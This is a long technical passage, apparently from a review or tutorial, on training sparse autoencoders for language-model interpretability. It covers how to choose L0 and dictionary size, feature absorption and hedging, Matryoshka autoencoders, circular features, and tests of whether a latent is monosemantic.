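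David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 must be set correctly. Using synthetic data with known features, they show that a dictionary trained at the wrong L0 learns the wrong directions, and that reconstruction error may not reveal this.

### Five features and an L0 slightly too low

Their smallest example has five features along perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions, so there is no superposition. Each feature is active on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to fire with each of the other four (correlation 0.4), which are uncorrelated with one another.

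A BatchTopK autoencoder trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained another at an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. They initialized it at the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction but none of each other's.

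When the correlation was −0.4, the same four latents picked up a negative amount of the first feature. Without correlation, the latents did not mix features. The mixing grew as the correlation got stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. When L0 was below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

Negative mixing could be the bigger problem in language, because most topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry, which might include a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

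### Why the wrong dictionary has a lower error

An example with two perpendicular features, A and B, shows why training can favor latents that mix features. Each feature has strength 1 when present. A appears alone on 40% of tokens, A and B appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest, so the true L0 is 1.2. Suppose only one latent can fire on each token.

With the correct dictionary, the autoencoder misses one feature whenever both are present, which gives a squared error of 1 on 40% of tokens, or 0.4 on average. Tilting A's latent 34 degrees towards B raises the error from 0 to 0.31 when A is alone but lowers it from 1 to 0.08 when both are present, so the average drops to 0.15. It is better still to keep A's latent pointing at A and point B's latent halfway between A and B. This dictionary reconstructs every token perfectly, even though none of its latents represents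 B.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for TopK autoencoders with tied weights and no offsets. Suppose that on some tokens latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but left out because the limit on firing latents has been reached. Tilting latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$ then changes the average squared error at a rate of

$$-2\, P\; \mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

where $P$ is the share of such tokens and $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$ is the average product of the two features' strengths on them. Strengths are positive, so the error falls. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and starting from it doesn't help.

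The proof only partly explains the experiments. It predicts positive mixing even between independent features, but the trained autoencoders didn't mix independent features and mixed negatively correlated ones with a negative sign. A likely reason is the decoder's offset, which the proof leaves out and which can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction. A latent then only has to correct for the feature being more or less common than usual when that latent fires, and this correction has the same sign as the correlation.

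### Fifty features, and what the error curve hides

The larger example has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and a true L0 of 11. The autoencoder trained at an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct.

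Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an autoencoder by hand from the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder, which had the wrong directions. The trained autoencoders had lower error than the correct one at L0 values below 11, so anyone comparing them there on the usual plot of error against L0 would have rejected the correct autoencoder.

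This may also be why Cunningham and colleagues saw no bend in their curve. Mixing features lowers the error most where L0 is too low, which is where a correct dictionary's error would rise steeply. Their L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which adds error gradually as the penalty increases. A smooth curve is therefore only weak evidence that no correct L0 exists.

The argument weakens the comparisons in the JumpReLU section, which ranked methods by reconstruction at equal L0. If the true L0 of the tested layers is above the range of L0 values compared, a method could rank higher partly because it mixes features more effectively.

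*SynthSAEBench*, by the same two researchers, shows on a larger synthetic problem that reconstruction and correctness can rank methods in opposite orders. The problem has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and some features can fire only when a more general one does. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders did the reverse. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed the data even better and matched the features even less well.

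JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored about the same on both measures, which is consistent with the earlier conclusion that the two are close. Error curves are still useful to someone who mainly wants accurate reconstructions, but they are a poor guide to whether the latents are right.

### What happens when L0 is too high

When more latents can fire than there are features to represent, the correct directions may no longer give a lower reconstruction error than incorrect ones. Take perpendicular features A and B again, with two latents that can both fire on every token, and tilt each latent's direction 11 degrees away from the other feature. The autoencoder can represent A alone as 1.06 times the first direction plus 0.21 times the second. It can also represent every other combination of A and B, and a ReLU encoder can compute the values exactly, so the error is zero, as it is with the correct dictionary.

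The correct dictionary needs only one latent when A occurs alone, but TopK and BatchTopK training don't reward using fewer latents. A JumpReLU penalty does, though only slightly when $\lambda$ is small.

Training recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. On the 50-feature problem, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one autoencoder at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both gradually to 11, and kept them there for the last sixth of training. The autoencoder that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. An L0 that is too low rewards mixed directions, so they form a local minimum that is hard to leave, while an L0 that is too high only fails to penalise them.

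An autoencoder can also activate far too many latents even under a sparsity penalty. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with about eight or fewer features active at a time. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary. The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 Plascencia required for a match.

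Doubling the training time at one setting changed almost nothing, and another 3,300 runs with ordinary small batches gave the same result. In one series, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the share of latents that fired from 30% to 48%, so a researcher should measure L0 and not assume that a larger penalty has lowered it. Plascencia counts any value above 0.00000001 as firing, so many of these firings may be tiny. The problem is also hard, because its features are packed much more densely than in the 50-feature example.

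### A test that doesn't need the true features

Nobody can compare a language model's dictionary with the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2 \lVert d_j \rVert_2} \right|$$

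where $m$ is the number of latents.

If two latents stand for perpendicular features but each direction also includes a third feature with a weight of 0.3, their cosine similarity is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ instead of 0. If the weights have opposite signs, the similarity is −0.09, which has the same absolute value. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.017 in the 2,304 dimensions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, so mixing that affects many latents should stand out.

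On the 50-feature problem, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the features shared 40 dimensions and their directions overlapped.

The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary, so an L0 chosen for one size may be wrong for another. With 25 latents for the 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. Having too few latents causes some mixing of its own, which the next section covers.

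The exact minimum is only a rough guide to the right L0. Real features may have similar directions because their meanings are related, and a dictionary that represents them correctly will have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$. The absolute value is therefore not very informative, and only dictionaries of the same size at the same site are comparable. Dead latents may still point in nearly random directions, which would pull the average towards the random level, so it makes sense to leave them out. The curve can also be nearly flat over a wide range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves consider the measure better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong than at finding the best one.

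### Results on Gemma and Llama

They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each and three random starts at each L0. $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum on Llama, but on Gemma it changed little over a wide range of L0, so the minimum was hard to locate. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200.

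The researchers checked this value with sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents. Performance across more than 100 such tasks also peaked at an L0 of about 200 in both models. This agreement is encouraging because probing uses human labels, while $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses only the decoder.

But the peak could have another cause. In *SynthSAEBench*, raising L0 made latents fire on more of the tokens where their feature was present, but also on more tokens where it was absent. The probing measure, F1, penalizes both missed and false firings, so it could peak at an intermediate L0 even if the directions stayed the same. The benchmark's true L0 was 34, and dictionaries of 4,096 latents did not fully recover the features at any L0 from 15 to 45. Their best average F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the activations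 with the correct labels.

Synthetic data, decoder similarity and probing together give fairly strong evidence that an L0 well below 200 harms these dictionaries. The evidence that 200 is the one correct value is weaker, because the flat stretch on Gemma would also fit a range of acceptable values.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. They also collected the reported L0 values for dictionaries on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and found that values below 100 were very common, even for large models. The Llama Scope dictionaries described in the previous section use 50. But the evidence for a higher L0 comes from a few layers of two small models, and nobody knows how the best L0 changes with model size.

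### JumpReLU tolerates a high L0 better

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 1 billion tokens, using most of Anthropic's 2025 recipe for the JumpReLU ones. At low L0, both had high $c_{\text{dec}}$ and did poorly at probing. BatchTopK reached its lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ at an L0 near 200, and JumpReLU at an L0 between 250 and 300. At higher L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less for JumpReLU, which also did much better at probing.

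They suspect that the difference comes from giving each latent its own threshold. After training, a BatchTopK autoencoder has one threshold for all latents, which may be too low for some and too high for others. To look for this, they projected activations onto the decoder directions. A direction that mixes in many features should give sizeable positive and negative values on unrelated text. The values were widely spread around zero at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much less so at 200. At 750, the spread around zero was even narrower, but a large group of values lay above 10. They read this as a sign that some latents had become cleaner while others were mixing in more features.

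The JumpReLU thresholds varied more between latents as L0 increased, which fits this explanation. But the two methods also have different losses. JumpReLU training penalizes every unneeded firing and adjusts the encoder and the thresholds together, so the thresholds may not fully explain the difference in results.

### What mathematics guarantees

Calling an L0 correct assumes that each activation has one correct sparse code. For a known dictionary, this is true under conditions that depend on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives the condition, often named after Donoho and Elad. If the number of nonzero entries in a code is less than half the spark, every other code for the same activation has more nonzero entries.

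The proof starts with two different codes that produce the same activation. Their difference combines the directions into zero, so it must have at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. The two codes together must then have at least that many nonzero entries, so if one has fewer than half the spark, the other has more than half.

The triangle from the first section has three directions in two dimensions. Any two are independent but all three are dependent, so its spark is 3, and the guarantee covers codes with one nonzero entry. It doesn't cover the code 1, 1, 0, and in fact 0, 0, −1 gives the same activation with fewer nonzero entries. (A sparse autoencoder rules out that alternative because its latents can't be negative.)

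Random directions in $n$ dimensions have a spark of $n + 1$, so in 64 dimensions every code with up to 32 nonzero entries is unique. Plascencia's data had about eight active features or fewer per activation, well below this limit. Each activation therefore had a unique sparsest code under the true dictionary, but the autoencoders still failed to find that dictionary.

The spark of a large dictionary is impractical to compute. A cruder condition uses $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions, and guarantees uniqueness when

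$$\lVert f \rVert_0 < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, this condition covers codes with up to five nonzero entries. Covering 200 would require $\mu$ to be below about 0.0025, and 32,768 directions can't be that close to perpendicular in 2,304 dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so codes with more nonzero entries may still be unique, but it doesn't guarantee uniqueness at the L0 values that matter here.

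A sparse autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary. In *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) prove that the data can determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The simplest case assumes that codes have at most $k$ nonzero entries, that no two such codes produce the same activation, and that the data contain enough varied combinations of features. The full theorem requires different codes to produce different activations only when the codes are built from certain combinations of features, so it also covers some dictionaries that give two different codes the same activation. When noise is small, the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to it.

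The theorem says nothing about an autoencoder whose L0 is too low, because such an autoencoder cannot reconstruct the data closely enough for the theorem to apply. The amount of data it asks for is also enormous. For $m$ features, a sufficient number of samples is

$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$$

That is 55 samples for five features with two active at a time, and about 18 trillion for 32,768 features with two active. Fewer samples may be enough, but Garfinkle and Hillar leave the minimum as an open problem.

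Another limit comes from the encoder. Vompa gives a number of dimensions that is enough to read $k$ active features with one dot product each, if the directions are random and no strength exceeds 1. Without noise, it is

$$n = \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error and $\delta$ is the probability of exceeding it. For 32,768 features in 2,304 dimensions, with an error of 0.5 and a 10% chance of failure, this covers only about 21 active features. The bound is conservative, and many features in a language model are probably weak and interfere less. Still, an encoder that has to separate 200 features is working far outside what the bound guarantees.

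Real activations probably violate the assumptions in other ways. Text doesn't supply every combination of features, and no amount of data can separate two features that always appear together at the same relative strength. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the strong correlations in language-model activations lead to dictionaries with many similar directions. This similarity breaks a standard condition for an L1 penalty to select the right latents, which is that the active directions must not resemble the inactive ones too closely. Silencing the wrong latents then takes a larger penalty, which increases shrinkage. At an L0 of about 22, the L1 autoencoders in that study underestimated latent values by about 25%.

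### A procedure for choosing L0

No existing method finds the right L0 reliably in a single run. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$, which worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. A small set of trial runs is safer:

1. Choose the layer, the site and the number of latents first, because the best L0 depends on them.
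2. Train BatchTopK dictionaries at widely spaced values, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Start each run well above its final L0 and lower it gradually. About 500 million tokens per run was enough to show the pattern on Gemma and Llama.
3. Plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0, leaving out dead latents. Find where it starts to rise sharply as L0 falls, and reject every value below that point.
4. If labelled data are available, run sparse probing on the remaining dictionaries. Give this more weight than small differences in $c_{\text{dec}}$, especially if the labels resemble the intended use.
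5. Among the values that do about equally well, take the lowest, since it gives the shortest explanations. Check how many of its latents fire on more than 10% of tokens.
6. Train the final dictionary at that value. If the trial runs leave a wide range open, JumpReLU with Anthropic's recipe is a sensible choice because it suffers less when L0 is too high.

If someone can read only 20 latents per token, it should be better to train at the L0 chosen above and then look only at the 20 strongest latents on each token than to train at an L0 of 20. In the 50-feature example, training at an L0 of five ruined the dictionary's directions, while limiting the correct dictionary to five latents made the reconstruction worse but left its directions correct.

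Someone who downloads a dictionary can apply part of the same test. If the publisher offers dictionaries with several values of L0 for the same layer and number of latents, the user can compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each from the decoder weights alone. If the dictionaries with the lowest L0 have a much higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than the rest, it is best to avoid them, even if their latents look tidy in a browser.

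## Choosing the number of latents

The procedure for choosing L0 takes the number of latents as given. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to that number too, because it keeps falling as the dictionary grows. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. As the number of latents rose from 768 to 98,304, with L0 staying between 35 and 44, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 and was still falling at the last doubling. We can't tell from the error alone whether the extra latents represent features that the smaller dictionaries missed or only split features that they already had.

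### Feature splitting

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary, groups of more specific latents replaced single latents. They called this feature splitting. With 512 latents, the dictionary had one for base64 text; with 4,096, it had three; and with 16,384, it had many more.

Of the three base64 latents, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit latent gives a low probability to the next token being a digit, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third fires on base64 text that encodes readable characters. It seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces. Nobody had looked for that distinction, so in this case splitting revealed something about the model.

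Split latents can also predict different words. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a more specific one for machine learning prose raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The latents don't form a tree, because some latents in a larger dictionary combine several from a smaller one.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions. A smaller dictionary would represent roughly the same features with less specific latents. If so, the exact number of latents matters little, and a small dictionary is a useful summary of a large one.

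But splitting can occur even when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two. A split therefore needs separate support, such as the decoded text in the base64 example, before it counts as evidence of extra features.

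### Is there a correct full set?

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries find "canonical units", their term for a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break into smaller parts).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a dictionary is complete by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into it. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the latent overlaps with ones already in the smaller dictionary, so the reconstruction counts the shared information twice. The cosine similarity between decoder directions predicts the outcome fairly well, and the paper uses a cut-off of 0.7 on GPT-2 to sort latents into these two groups.

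Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the next smaller dictionary, which had 768. One of these 657 fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. A small dictionary therefore misses some features that a larger one contains, which makes it a less faithful summary than Bricken and colleagues had hoped.

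A large dictionary can learn combinations of features instead of the individual features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, but two must fire each time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one must fire, so a sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" plus "square" even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

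Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The second autoencoder's latents also resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

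This is good evidence that none of the dictionaries they tested is both complete and atomic, but weaker evidence that no ideal set exists. The parts explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest could be specific to each latent. Shi and colleagues also point out that the test covers only the decoder weights, not how the model uses them. Bricken and colleagues had expected related features to have similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. A genuine Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with that of a scientist feature would produce much the same decomposition. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

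### Absorption

A large dictionary can also damage the general latents that it keeps. Suppose a model has a feature for animals and another for lions, with perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each. Every lion token is also an animal token, so the activation on "lion" is the sum of both directions. Two dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
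| Another animal | "animal" fires at 1 | "animal" fires at 1 |
| Lion | "animal" and "lion" each fire at 1 | only "lion" fires, at 1.41 |
| L1 penalty on a lion token | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |
| L0 penalty on a lion token | $2\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |

In the absorbed version, the lion latent's decoder direction points halfway between the two features, so the latent also adds the animal part. The animal latent's encoder subtracts the lion direction from the animal direction, so it reads 1 for other animals and 0 for lions. Someone who looks at the tokens where the animal latent fires will see only animals and may never learn that it doesn't fire on lions.

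The L1 penalty falls with every small step from the separate version towards the absorbed one, so training can move there gradually. An L0 penalty falls only once the animal latent reaches zero. TopK has no penalty, but when the animal latent is inactive, another latent can take its place among the $k$ and reduce the error elsewhere. All of this can happen without superposition, since the two directions here are perpendicular.

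Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and produced it with four synthetic features. When all four fired independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one could fire only if another did, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two.

"A is for Absorption" used spelling to look for feature absorption in a language model, because every word has a known first letter. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then looked for the matching latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. One latent in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S", but it didn't fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction contains only about a fifth as much of the S direction as the main latent's does, but it fires about five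 times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the S direction from that latent.

### How common is it?

Chanin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if the classifier correctly identified its first letter, every main latent for that letter was inactive, and a single other latent had clearly the largest effect on the spelling. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of tokens the classifier got right. Average rates reached about 35% in the worst dictionaries. The rate rose as L0 fell, and was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000. It showed no obvious pattern across layers.

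The activation function doesn't prevent it. Besides the JumpReLU dictionaries of Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in L1 and TopK dictionaries that they trained on smaller Llama and Qwen models. They trained too few of these to rank the methods. In a later comparison on GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured absorption in ten families of concepts, such as countries and animals. TopK averaged 53% and BatchTopK 55%, and the TopK figure varied by 18 points between runs. (Their measure includes partial absorption, so these figures aren't comparable with the 35%.)

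The spelling measure probably misses cases of absorption, because it doesn't count those where the main latent fires too weakly or where several latents share the absorption. But it also relies on cut-offs set by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated its false positive rate. It covers only one task.

A higher L0 reduces absorption but makes latents fire on more wrong tokens. The first-letter latents were most accurate overall at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below the L0 of about 200 that worked best in the previous section's probing tests. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an ideal L0 from their result, because it varied by letter.

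Absorption also doesn't always occur when one feature implies another. In some of the synthetic runs by Plascencia, every feature belonged to such a pair, yet no latent merged the two members of a pair. Those autoencoders still performed poorly, recovering few features of any kind. Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 helped more than any other change, but raised the share of recovered features only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

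### Hedging

A smaller dictionary has less feature absorption, but it blends features together. Suppose a fifth of animal tokens are lions, and the dictionary has only one latent for the animal and lion features. If that latent points exactly along the animal feature, it misses the lion part of lion tokens, and the average squared error over animal tokens is 0.2. Tilting it 13 degrees towards the lion feature lowers the average to 0.15, although it then reconstructs every other animal slightly wrongly.

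Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained a one-latent autoencoder on two features in the same proportions, and the latent picked up about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one, which matches the 13-degree tilt. Hedging resembles the mixing that a low L0 causes, except that here the autoencoder has no second latent.

Hedging needs only a correlation between features. If two features tend to occur together but neither implies the other, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent hedging, because a latent that blends them also fires when only the second feature is present. The penalty doesn't help when one feature implies the other or when the two are negatively correlated. With a negative correlation, the latent picks up a negative amount of the second feature.

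To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had included parts of missing features, those parts should shrink once the new latents are added. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond the movement expected along random directions. In one case, adding a latent for stylesheets caused the largest such change in a latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link to stylesheets.

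Experiments covered dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, mostly on Gemma 2 2B. Hedging, the blending of features in one latent, was far worse at 4,096 latents or fewer but was still present at the largest size. L0 affected hedging much less than the number of latents did. BatchTopK dictionaries hedged more than L1 ones, plausibly because they lack the L1 penalty, which discourages some of the blending.

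Shi and colleagues fairly object that a blended latent isn't always a mistake. A language model may itself store two correlated features as one, in which case a dictionary that blends them describes the model correctly. The measurements on Gemma can't show whether a blend comes from the model or from the dictionary.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each inside the next like Russian dolls. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

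$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes, such as 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction using only the first $m$ latents. The training loss also includes an auxiliary term for dead latents.

Suppose the animal latent is among the first 128 and the lion latent is not. On a lion token, the smallest dictionary can't use the lion latent, so its squared error is 1 if the animal latent fires and 2 if absorption keeps it silent. Absorption therefore adds 1 to this dictionary's error, which counts against the saving it brings.

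In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. With 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had much less absorption than the standard ones and did better at probing and at removing chosen concepts. It reconstructed activations slightly worse and took modestly longer to train.

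The advantage may not carry over to every model. In the GPT-2 comparison by Dalili and Mahdavi, Matryoshka training reduced absorption in the concept families to 46%, but BatchTopK did better on first letters. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear across training runs or sparsity levels.

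The inner dictionaries are also very small, so they hedge, a problem that reconstruction error doesn't show. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving them less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder while hedging adds it, so the two can partly cancel, though no single weight can balance them for every feature. The researchers trained ten autoencoders for each setting on Gemma 2 2B. Giving each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka training on several tests, including sparse probing, and still kept absorption low. On one test of removing unwanted concepts, more weight on the small dictionaries worked better, which the researchers couldn't explain.

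### Breaking up the pattern in the data

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) change the text instead of the dictionary. They replace a random 30% of tokens with "..." before running the language model, then train the autoencoder on the resulting activations. This is meant to weaken the co-occurrence patterns that encourage absorption.

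They tested it on Matryoshka dictionaries of 4,096 latents. On a scale where a higher score means less absorption, the results were:

| L0 | Pythia-160M, normal text | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma 2 2B, normal text | Gemma 2 2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

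At an L0 of 20, masking reduced explained variance by up to one percentage point. The gains were small, and on Gemma they disappeared at an L0 of 80, where little absorption was left to remove. Raising L0 from 20 to 40 helped more than masking did. Masking weakens the cause of absorption but doesn't remove it, because every lion token is still an animal token. The autoencoder is also trained on activations from text damaged by masking, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how the model handles ordinary text.

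For most users, the choice of dictionary size depends on what they want to detect. A rare, specific concept may need a very large dictionary. For a broad concept, a Matryoshka dictionary is a better first choice than a large ordinary one. It's also worth collecting examples of the broad concept and examining those that don't activate the chosen latent.

### Concepts that are not single directions

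Some splitting may come from features that no single direction can represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up two dimensions, and the months of the year in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 also has clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 such questions about days correctly, according to Shi and colleagues, so the presence of a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

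Sparse codes represent circles inefficiently. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on a circle exactly, with at most two firing at a time. If only one may fire, each latent covers a short arc, so keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it within 1% takes 315. (The seven weekdays alone would need only seven.) Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this for features of any dimension. They also show that an L1 penalty favours extra latents even where a few would be enough. With two perpendicular latents, the penalty for a point halfway between them is 1.41 times what it would be if the point had its own latent. Their proof about the penalty doesn't cover TopK.

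Of 77 latents selected from one Mistral 7B dictionary for responding to the names of months, the 12 most important accounted for only 28% of the set's activity. Shi and colleagues report a similar result by Bhalla and colleagues for five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. Capturing a curved concept took far more latents than the concept has dimensions, and single latents covered local stretches of it. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit.

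Dalili and Mahdavi address this problem by letting latents fire in groups. Their autoencoder for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six latents, and the 20 strongest groups fire on each token. A penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within each group. In Mistral 7B, a single group represented the months in a circle, in calendar order.

On GPT-2, first-letter absorption by the strictest measure fell to 8.7% with the groups, from 21.4% for the best ordinary dictionary. Absorption in the concept families fell to 24%, from 46% for Matryoshka, but that comparison favours the groups because it scores a whole group against single latents. The groups reconstructed less well, preserving 98.7% of the layer's contribution to prediction, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for the others, so they lost more than three times as much. A language model's descriptions of the groups were also less accurate, scoring 83%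 compared with 86% to 88% for the others. Even a reader who knows that a group represents months still has up to six numbers to interpret.

It is still unclear whether the circles are real features. Shi and colleagues cite work by Prieto and colleagues in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features produced a similar circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the days of the week in ordinary text, where activations often fall between two days. It tests whether these activations are intermediate positions on a ring or shifts caused by the context by putting each of the seven days at the end of the same passage and subtracting their average activation. If the days are seven separate spokes, a dictionary with one latent for each day describes them correctly, and grouping those latents would hide the model's real features.

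## Testing whether one latent stands for one thing

A well-chosen L0 and dictionary size still leave every latent without a label. Bricken and colleagues set out five claims to check before saying that a latent stands for a particular context:

1. When the latent fires, the context is usually present (specificity).
2. When the context is present, the latent usually fires (sensitivity).
3. The latent has a matching effect on the model's output.
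4. The latent is not simply a copy of one neuron.
5. A dictionary trained on a different model contains a similar latent (universality).

Towards Monosemanticity checked these claims for four latents from its dictionary of 4,096, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew script. The paper acknowledges cherry-picking these four because a program can recognise their contexts from the characters alone. Such a program would be hard to write for most latents, such as one that responds to text about fantasy games. The four cases can therefore show that some latents stand for one thing, but other tests, covered in the next section, are needed to judge how interpretable the typical latent is.

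### The detector

To test the first two claims, the researchers needed to know which tokens are Arabic without using the latent. They gave each piece of text $s$ a score:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

This log-likelihood ratio is positive when the text is more probable in the given context than in the training data as a whole. They estimated $P(s)$ by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in $s$.

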